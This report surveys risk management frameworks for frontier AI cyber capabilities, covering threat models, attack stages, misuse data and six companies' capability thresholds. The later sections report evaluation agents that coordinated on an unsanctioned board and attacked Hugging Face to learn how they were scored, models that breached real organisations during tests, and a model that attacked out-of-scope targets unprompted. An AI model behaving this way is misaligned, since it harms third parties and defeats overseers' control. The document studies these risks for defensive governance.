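# Risk management frameworks for the cyber capabilities of frontier AI

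## What a risk management framework for AI cyber capabilities contains

A risk management framework for the cyber capabilities of frontier AI is a written procedure for deciding what a developer may do with a model that can find and attack weaknesses in computer systems. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a model's cyber capability is its ability to find, exploit, repair or detect such weaknesses. The developer works out who might misuse the model and what steps they would take, tests what the model can do, adds protections, and decides whether the remaining danger is small enough for release. Several large AI companies have published such policies, which usually also cover other severe risks, such as biological weapons.

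Cyber capability is hard to manage because defenders and attackers want much the same thing from a model.

### One flaw, two uses

In the summer of 2024, an AI agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database program, and repaired it without human help. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can run programs, read the results and try again over many steps. This happened in a competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Chris Meserole described the episode to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

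A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security. An exploit is a working method or piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that those responsible for the software do not know about or have not yet been able to fix.

Before the agent could write the patch, it had to learn where the program fails and what input makes it fail. Anyone writing an exploit has to learn the same things, which is why people in the field call the capability dual-use, meaning usable for both defence and attack, often by the same steps. The later steps differ, since the attacker has to turn the failure into control of somebody's machine, while the defender has to write a repair that breaks nothing else and get it to everyone who runs the program.

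Maintainers can be slow to patch the vulnerabilities reported to them. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and told their maintainers about an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities, of which 75 had been patched by 22 May 2026. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down. Defenders gain little from a finding until a maintainer acts on it, but attackers can use one without a maintainer's cooperation.

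The available safeguards also depend on who runs the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can block requests, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot block requests to those copies.

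### The ordinary cycle and SaferAI's version of it

Other dangerous industries have managed risk for decades using a fairly standard cycle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it using ISO 31000, the general international standard. An organisation first decides what the exercise covers and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each outcome is, and compares the result with the limit it set. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it, which in safety work means lowering its likelihood or severity. It keeps monitoring the risk and makes named people responsible for each part of the cycle.

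Inherent risk is the risk before treatment, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Mature industries set a numerical limit on residual risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An organisation should set its limit before seeing its results, because otherwise it can always choose a limit that it has already met.

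*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, adapts this cycle to AI. It criticises the policies that AI companies had published by then because none contained a well-defined risk tolerance, and because the companies neither quantified risks nor searched for them systematically. SaferAI's framework has four components: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Governance is a separate component because AI has so little outside regulation. Each risk has an owner in senior management, the board oversees management, and independent auditors check the process.

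The central part of the framework converts harm into things a developer can measure. Analysts write a step-by-step scenario, such as a criminal group using a model to discover vulnerabilities and then spreading malware, and assign probabilities to the steps. The developer sets a risk tolerance, for example a maximum yearly chance that somebody uses the model to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses a "key risk indicator", such as the model's score on a hacking test, and a "key control indicator", such as how often users bypass the model's refusals. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, development stops until it can.

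Once a developer fixes any two of tolerance, capability and control, the third follows. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model without safeguards would bring a 5% chance per year of a major attack, and that the tolerance is 1%. Safeguards would then have to cut the risk by at least 80%. If the best available safeguards only halve it, the developer must keep to models whose risk without safeguards is 2% or less. Campos and colleagues think that real developers are mostly in this second position, because few mitigations exist for the gravest risks, which leaves capability as what they can vary.

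The 5% would be hard to estimate. SaferAI proposes asking panels of experts, for instance, which task a model would have to complete before a crime group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given set of controls keeps risk under the tolerance. In an example they label fictional, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. In June 2026, Meserole reported that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in Cybench. Each time a model completes every task in a test, a rule of this form needs a new test and a new round of expert judgement.

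### From the Seoul commitments to the Frontier Model Forum's report

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the best-known early ones. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to produce such frameworks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, among them Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Companies without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

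The commitments, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), follow the ordinary risk management cycle quite closely. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close their models came to them, and to explain how they would keep risk within bounds. They would develop and deploy further only if they judged that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

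Later additions brought the number of signatories to twenty, by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count. Companies were slower to publish frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the number that had frameworks at twelve or more, over twice the earlier figure.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, took on the job of turning these general promises into working guidance. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Meserole is its executive director. The Forum's *Publications* page lists a brief on the components of safety frameworks from November 2024, another on thresholds from February 2025, and four technical reports from April to August 2025 on assessments, thresholds, mitigations and outside evaluators. The Forum published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) on 13 February 2026. It was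 the first report in that series on a single field of risk.

The Frontier Model Forum issued the cyber report under its own name and based it on discussions among experts at its member firms. The emerging industry consensus it describes is therefore mainly among six companies that build the models. These companies know their models better than outsiders do, and the report is good evidence of what they do and where they agree. It is much weaker evidence that their methods work, and the Forum says that many of the safeguards still need research to validate them.

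### Misusing a model and stealing one

The Forum's report covers attacks that a model carries out by itself and harm that people use a model to do to other systems. It does not cover protecting the models themselves, which is easy to confuse with managing these risks because both involve computer security.

Campos and colleagues distinguish deployment measures from containment measures. Deployment measures limit what a model will do for its users, such as supplying an exploit against SQLite. They include filters on requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and checks on who the customer is. Containment measures, such as isolated storage and programmes against disloyal insiders, are meant to stop intruders from copying the model's weights from the developer's servers. The Seoul signatories promised work on both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting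 and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* makes the same distinction, listing unauthorised access to models under "threats" and advanced cyber capabilities under "capabilities of concern".

A developer needs both security against theft of the model's weights and safeguards against misuse. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a successful theft undoes much of the work on misuse. In SaferAI's fictional rule about Cybench, the required security level measures how hard the model is to steal, so meeting it would not stop a paying subscriber from asking the model for an exploit. Adversarial distillation, which Meserole warned Congress about, bypasses both protections. A rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gains the capability without the safeguards or any access to the weights.

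The boundary is somewhat unclear for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum excludes jailbreak prevention, along with secure access. But jailbreaks are one of the most common ways to misuse a model, and the Forum recommends that developers include them when testing safeguards.

### The parts of a cyber framework

A framework for cyber capabilities needs a threat model, a threshold, an assessment, safeguards, access rules, a review procedure, an estimate of benefit, and a rule for accepting residual risk. The Forum's report contains a good deal of guidance on the first six and much less on the last two.

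A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps, against what targets and with what result. For a flaw like the one in SQLite, it might describe a low-skilled gang that uses an agent to find a zero-day and break into hospitals. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to write down their assumptions and look for the steps where attackers now get stuck, because an AI model would help them most there.

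The threshold is the level of ability, such as finding and exploiting zero-days without human help, at which the developer must do more. Companies mostly define it by capability, which is easier to measure than risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that it is more principled to state the risk directly, for example as a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Assessment then provides evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold. The Forum advises against relying on any single test.

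Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance or the harm of misuse. The Forum sorts them into limits on what the model can do, training in how it responds, detection of misuse, control of access, and help for defenders elsewhere. Access control is useful in cybersecurity because a software maintainer and an attacker may send identical requests about the same flaw, which makes it impossible to distinguish them by the request alone. Restricting who may ask sometimes helps, though credentials can be false and some employees of honest organisations are dishonest.

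A framework also includes reviews to keep it current, because attackers find new ways around safeguards and incident reports can overturn the assumptions in a threat model. Campos and colleagues recommend a register that lists each risk's owner, inherent and residual levels, indicators, mitigation status and next actions.

The estimate of benefit describes what defenders would gain from a release, such as finding and patching flaws they would otherwise have missed. The Frontier Model Forum writes that firms must weigh such gains, but it does not list an estimate of them among a framework's core components. Some companies do refer to benefits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic weighed risks and benefits in defining the deployment standards in its 2025 policy. Releasing a model that finds zero-days fits the conditions under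 which Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis works poorly: safety is critical, uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

The remaining component is the rule for residual risk. The Seoul wording about keeping residual risk below the threshold has a clear meaning only if the threshold is itself a level of risk. Safeguards lower risk without lowering capability, since a model that can write an exploit keeps that ability when the developer adds a filter. Companies that use capability thresholds therefore also need to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and they need a standard for doing so.

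Campos and colleagues propose that regulators set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as they do in aviation. The Frontier Model Forum does not go that far, but it expressly declines to settle the matter for its members. It writes that developers can be open about their thresholds and decisions, but that making the final decision on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires input from cybersecurity experts, policymakers and other stakeholders, as well as "appropriate governance structures". The Forum does not specify who should collect that input or how to decide when those people disagree.

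## Who could cause harm, and by what steps

A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. A developer can use one to connect its AI model's success on hard hacking exercises to an attack that a particular kind of person could carry out. Without that connection, the developer may not know whether the AI model's skill puts anyone in more danger.

Suppose five criminals want a ransom from a regional hospital network. They can run other people's hacking software, but they cannot find a new vulnerability or write an exploit. They have an AI model subscription and a few months to spare. The hospitals use old equipment and install patches late. If the attack succeeds, staff lose access to patient records and surgeons cancel operations for weeks.

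That specifies the actor, the skill, the target and, roughly, the damage. It also contains assumptions that might be false, such as that the hospitals keep no usable backups. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting from the worst outcomes and working back to the people who could cause them, using historical cases such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread through companies worldwide in 2017. A historical case for the hospital example is the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, in which criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The example still lacks the steps of the attack.

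### The stages of an attack

Security specialists often describe the steps with the "kill chain", a seven-stage model from the American defence company Lockheed Martin. In reconnaissance, the gang learns which of the hospitals' systems face the internet and who works there. In weaponisation it prepares the malware, and in delivery it gets the malware to the hospitals, perhaps by email. In exploitation, a vulnerability, or an employee who opens the wrong file, lets the malware run. Installation gives the gang access that survives a restart. Command and control is the channel the gang uses to send instructions to the infected machines. In the last stage, actions on objectives, the gang does what it set out to do, in this case locking the records and demanding money.

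The chain is useful to defenders because the gang has to complete every stage, so the hospitals can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a much more detailed catalogue of what attackers have done in real incidents. ATT&CK's "tactics" are attackers' goals, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it, and its "techniques" are the specific methods they use. While the kill chain puts the parts of an attack in order, ATT&CK gives them common names so that analysts at different companies can tell whether they have seen the same behaviour.

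### Finding the hardest stage

Analysts call the stages that cost attackers most, or stop them altogether, bottlenecks.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examines thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, the Equifax data breach and the attack on the Irish health service. Ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, estimated the working days and money that a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage of each attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

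| Stage | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |

Weaponisation is the most costly stage by a clear margin. On these averages, a model that halved its cost would reduce the cost of a whole attack by about 18%, while a model that eliminated the cost of installation would save only 3%. If weaponisation cost nothing, reconnaissance would make up about 30% of the remaining cost. The bottleneck changes as models improve, so analysts have to repeat the exercise.

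With only thirteen attacks, a single one can change an average greatly. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 when Rodriguez and colleagues left out SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation that reached its victims through a software supplier.

A larger difficulty is that the survey prices the work of a Google specialist, and the hospital gang does not have one. If none of its members can write malware that gets past the hospitals' defences, extra days will not help them much. A model that can do the work for them is then worth far more to them than the percentages suggest. (They might also buy the malware from another criminal, in which case the model would add less.)

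### Seven patterns from 12,000 cases

A developer could write thousands of threat models as narrow as one gang attacking one hospital network, so Rodriguez and colleagues wanted a small set that would represent the rest. They started with a Google Threat Intelligence Group catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts, from over 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. They added incident records from Mandiant, Google's breach-response business, and from a Washington think tank. They then chose attack types that were common, caused serious damage, and seemed likely to be helped by AI.

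This left seven patterns:

- phishing, which tricks people into opening a file or giving up a password
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's input fields to reach its database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit

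The patterns overlap. The hospital gang would probably start with phishing and then use malware, and a zero-day can enable almost any other attack. The patterns also aren't a count of what attackers do with AI, because the researchers also chose them for what AI might do in future. Many of the recorded cases were fairly mundane, such as researching published vulnerabilities or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. Google's analysts can only record the attackers they notice.

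Rodriguez and colleagues compare the set of seven attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians price every year to measure inflation. A developer could likewise estimate what the same seven attacks would cost with each new model. The developer would test the model on tasks drawn from the bottleneck stages and measure how much time or skill it saves. The developer would then convert the test result into a change in the cost of an attack, which a hospital's security staff can use, unlike a score on a puzzle.

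Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded at 40% of tasks that involved staying hidden but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. The model is long out of date, but this result fits later evidence rather well. They concluded that developers' tests paid too little attention to how attackers avoid detection and keep their access.

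### Novices, criminal groups and states

The same model helps different attackers in different ways. A novice gains abilities they did not have. A criminal group usually has some skill and can buy more, so a model mostly saves it time and money. The most capable attackers are "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced groups, often working for a state, that break into a network and stay there. They can already do nearly everything a current model can do, but a model lets them do it to more targets at once.

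Rodriguez and colleagues call the first kind of gain capability uplift and the second throughput uplift. Most frontier AI frameworks focus on capability uplift. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they concentrate on how AI could lower the barriers for low-skilled attackers and generally do not address thresholds for highly skilled ones, although Amazon's refers to a "moderately skilled actor".

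Starting with novices is reasonable because there are many of them and people with little skill have the most to gain. The Forum adds that highly skilled groups may get less immediate value from the models and may pay more attention to international norms, though it concedes that these groups may be capable of the greatest harm.

The point about norms is weak. Rodriguez and colleagues classify four of their thirteen attacks as state espionage, and governments are widely thought to be behind several of the others, including Stuxnet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects states such as China and Russia to remain the greatest threat. It also warns of repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026). The agency reports that Russian groups have been adapting and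 retraining openly available models for intelligence work.

The Forum leaves open how to add up small gains across many people. Suppose a model raises each gang's yearly chance of shutting down a hospital from 1% to 2%, and a thousand gangs use it. That would mean ten more shutdowns a year on average. A developer who checks only whether the model lets one novice do something spectacular would miss this increase.

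### What attackers have done with the models

Developers can check a threat model against the people they catch. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 actions to entries in ATT&CK. The sample is not representative of misuse, because it includes only accounts with enough detail for the matching and omits attackers who escaped notice.

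The accounts mostly used Claude, Anthropic's model, for the early stages of an attack, which is consistent with the Google survey. About 69% used it to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 6.5% used it for "lateral movement", or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. This suggests that most attackers used the model to prepare and, if they got inside the victim's network, did the work there in other ways.

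Attackers' technical sophistication was a poor guide to the risk they posed. Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the attacker's intent and sophistication, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The correlation between technical sophistication and the rest of the score was only 0.28. The median account used 16 ATT&CK techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have pointed to a mature and well-funded operation five years earlier. If the model supplies this range of techniques, analysts can no longer infer much about attackers from it.

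The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They report that accounts engaged in lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, but their scoring weights that activity heavily, which may produce some of the gap.

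The highest-scoring account belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic had reported in November 2025. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to existing security-testing tools and let it run much of the operation. The agent surveyed the targets, broke in, explored the internal networks, gathered data and changed its approach when it encountered something unexpected. People set the strategy and directed the final extraction of the data.

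This operation scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so counting techniques would not have singled it out. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent, which linked the stages together and decided what to try next. They point out that ATT&CK has no entry for this behavior.

Rating the difficulty of each stage of an attack separately can obscure a skill that several stages require. The hospital gang lacks a malware author, but it also lacks somebody who can work through an unfamiliar network and find the patient records. The Google survey spreads this work over several stages, so it hardly looks like a bottleneck. For a gang without a skilled operator it may be the most important one, and the espionage campaign is evidence that an agent can do much of the work. That evidence comes from the company that makes the agent,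 which can see the attackers' instructions when outsiders cannot, but is also assessing its own product.

### The rise in automated attacks in late 2026

The NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages that direct AI agents to probe a system for weaknesses. Security firms had built these frameworks for authorised testing, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. Both routes largely avoided developers' account checks.

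Some of the attacks knocked services offline or breached systems, according to O Liberal, a Brazilian newspaper. The NCSC nevertheless stressed that the attacks were ordinary. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents used tools available to any typical attacker. The attackers had gained speed and persistence at low cost. The software has also spread widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* (2026) reports that the intelligence firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running it on 8,105 machines, though the count does not measure how many of the operators were criminals.

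Frameworks that focus mainly on zero-days could miss incidents like these, in which the attackers targeted weaknesses such as default passwords and careless configuration. Most intrusions start this way. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports, citing the NCSC's annual review, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote-access services.

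The hospital threat model therefore needs changing, because its gang could just as well use an agent to try every login page and forgotten server the hospitals own, day and night, until one lets it in, as to find a zero-day. The stage that is hardest without AI then takes more labour than brilliance, and there were never enough skilled people willing to do such dull work against every hospital in the country. Much of the NCSC's advice to defenders is meant to make these attacks laborious again, for example with limits on repeated requests and decoy credentials that raise an alarm and waste an agent's time.

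### Harm without a malicious user

In all of these cases, someone intended to steal or do damage. Some frameworks also cover unintended harm, which used to seem rather theoretical.

From 11 to 13 July 2026 an attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking ability.

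METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents in the evaluation were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

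The usual threat model fits this case poorly because it considers a malicious user's skill and motive, and there was no malicious user. The operator was a legitimate company with permission to run the model, and the victim was a third party connected to the score. Screening customers and blocking suspicious requests do not address this kind of attack, because the model starts on an authorised task and then goes beyond it.

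On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since measured how often a model acts outside its authorised scope. It ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside that scope without being asked to. Such an attack goes through a supplier to reach its customers. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 6.3%. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

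The 29.2% figure comes from tests with the filters off and simulated targets, so it is more relevant to laboratories and does not estimate what happens when ordinary customers use Astra. A developer measuring a model's full ability has good reason to switch the filters off too, and then relies on the test environment to contain the agents. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that a more capable model will stay within its scope better.

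### What this means for tests and for defenders

A hacking evaluation is itself hazardous, so the developer needs a threat model for it, with the agent as the actor and the rest of the internet among the possible targets. The threat model should assume that the agent will look for ways out of the test environment, including through other agents. The evaluation should record whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope as well as whether it finished the task, since a model that finished by attacking a third party would otherwise get a full score.

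Speed also matters. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. In a statement on the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and wrote that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency's interim advice to organisations that use AI agents covers human oversight, isolated environments, access controls, monitoring and a way to halt an agent quickly.

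Defenders can also cause harm when they test live systems. A hospital network might use an AI agent to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. The network connects to laboratories, insurers and equipment makers, none of which agreed to a test. If the agent follows a weakness into a supplier's system, the hospital has attacked the supplier. Even on the hospital's own systems, an agent that tries an exploit on a medical scanner in use may break it.

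In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, David Chismon of the NCSC calls it an "inconvenient truth" that attackers can use AI agents more freely than defenders can. The NCSC proposes estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first. Often these are tasks in which the agent advises a person without changing the system. Chismon thinks more research is needed to show conclusively that a "low risk" action really is low risk, and that organisations should meanwhile improve their security in the traditional way.

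## Capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards

After describing an attack in a threat model, the developer has to decide how capable an AI model must be before that attack calls for more than the usual precautions. When a model crosses that threshold, the developer must take the steps it committed to beforehand, such as further review, restricting access or halting training.

### Four kinds of threshold

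A compute threshold counts the calculations used to train a model. The developer knows this number almost exactly, even before any testing. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) required a first round of assessment for any model whose initial training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Microsoft described the correlation between compute and performance as imperfect, and it has since dropped that trigger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) instead requires assessment of any model covered by the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California or New York. Compute also doesn't measure hacking ability in particular, since a model trained mostly on poetry could use as much compute as one trained mostly on code.

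A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a zero-day vulnerability without human help. Developers can test for such capabilities, which relate more directly to the danger than the amount of compute does. Choosing tests that reflect the danger is difficult, because a model may do well on exercises but badly against a real network. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum considers capability a better proxy for risk than compute.

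An outcome threshold is defined by the harm a model could enable. For the hospital gang described earlier, the threshold might be that the model would let five criminals shut down a regional hospital network. Such thresholds describe what people worry about, but developers struggle to write enough realistic scenarios, and nobody can test one on a working hospital. Meta is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum with outcome thresholds for cyber. According to the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Meta rates a model by what it could enable in a closed deployment, a limited release or a release of its weights, so the same model could receive different ratings depending on how Meta plans to release it.

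A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues consider this the more principled approach. It is the most direct of the four but also the hardest to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the likelihood reliably.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers use compute to decide which models to examine, then compare each one with a known reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. This approach saves effort, but it could miss a small model trained specifically for hacking.

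The Forum classes Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold, but the company has to estimate risk to apply it. A model reaches the threshold if it helps with attacks enough to add "expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm is likelihood multiplied by damage. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, one quantity the company uses is how far a model could reduce the cost of carrying out a high-impact attack.

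### The thresholds of six companies

The Frontier Model Forum compiled its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since published new versions of their frameworks but kept the wording of their cyber levels. Anthropic's row may be out of date, because a comprehensive rewrite of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). An "exploit chain" in the table is a series of exploits that an attacker uses one after another.

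| Company | Type | What a model must be able to do | Wording as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capability | Give a moderately skilled person, with roughly undergraduate knowledge of offensive security, material uplift beyond other public tools, enough to discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Capability | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect | January 2026 |
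| Google DeepMind | Capability | *Cyber uplift level 1:* help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | April 2026 |
| Meta | Outcome | *Cyber 1:* compromise a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, automatically and from end to end. *Cyber 2:* automatically find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. *Cyber 3:* cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | January 2026 |
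| Microsoft | Capability | *Medium:* partly automate simple tasks, such as choosing targets, for low-skilled attackers. *High:* give low-to-medium-skilled attackers meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks. *Critical:* give low-skilled attackers meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enable well-resourced experts to use novel, effective strategies against hardened targets | February 2026 |
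| OpenAI | Capability | *High:* remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, including by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws. *Critical:* develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | April 2025 |

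The companies attach different consequences to these levels. Microsoft can release a model rated Low or Medium under its ordinary rules. A model rated High or Critical needs further review and mitigations, and Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot lower the rating to Medium or below.

Google DeepMind has a single capability level for cyber, with an "alert threshold" set slightly below it so that a model does not cross the level unnoticed between assessments. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold but not the level itself, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In April 2026, the company added lower "tracked capability levels" to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). These cover weapons of mass destruction and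 the risks of AI research and misalignment, but not cyber, although the cheap automated attacks that British officials reported in late 2026 are a fair example of harm that is serious but not severe in the company's sense.

### Help for non-experts, and attacks without people

Two model capabilities recur in most of the table: significantly helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an attack from beginning to end without human help.

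Help for non-experts can be specialised knowledge, step-by-step instructions or troubleshooting when something fails. Such help matters because skill currently limits how many people can do serious damage. However, the companies' thresholds cover different people. Microsoft's High level would cover the hospital gang, while Amazon's threshold describes somebody who has studied the subject.

Attacks without human intervention matter because labour also limits how many targets attackers can reach. Five criminals can break into only as many hospitals as their working hours allow, while an AI agent can work on many targets at once, around the clock. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attacks at this speed and scale could overwhelm human defenders.

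A model that can run a whole attack and is easy to operate has probably also crossed the non-expert threshold, since its operator needs little skill. But a model might talk a novice through an intrusion that it could not carry out alone, and a developer that tested only for autonomous attacks would miss this ability.

The phrase "without human intervention" is also stricter than it may seem. Read strictly, it would exclude the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, because people still set the strategy for the agent. A threshold that requires full autonomy would trigger safeguards too late for campaigns of this kind. OpenAI's High level is better in this respect because a model can reach it by removing a bottleneck, even if people are still involved.

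### "Significant", "hardened" and "well-protected"

Several companies require the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves how much uplift that is, and that this makes it hard to compare companies' safety standards.

Whether the help a model gives attackers counts as significant depends partly on the baseline. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares attackers who have the model with attackers who have no generative AI. Amazon compares its model with other publicly available tools. A model slightly better than its rivals could therefore be significant by Google DeepMind's baseline but immaterial by Amazon's.

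A capability threshold also needs a unit of measurement. If a model raises a criminal gang's yearly chance of success from 1% to 2%, it doubles the chance but adds only one percentage point. Another model might leave the chance unchanged but cut the work from twenty days to two. An honest person could describe either effect as significant or not.

A "hardened" target is one that its owner has taken steps to secure. OpenAI requires "reasonably hardened" targets for its High level and "hardened" ones for Critical, but doesn't explain the difference in its definitions of the levels. Meta gives examples of best-practice protection: the network has every patch installed, and users need a second proof of identity besides a password. The Forum finds limited consensus on what counts as best practice.

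Some such qualifier is necessary, because some servers will always have default passwords, and almost any model can break into those. But the qualifier excludes many real victims, such as the hospitals in the example, which install patches late. A model that could shut down hundreds of networks like theirs but could not break into a bank's would not meet Meta's first threshold, even if its attacks forced surgeons to cancel operations.

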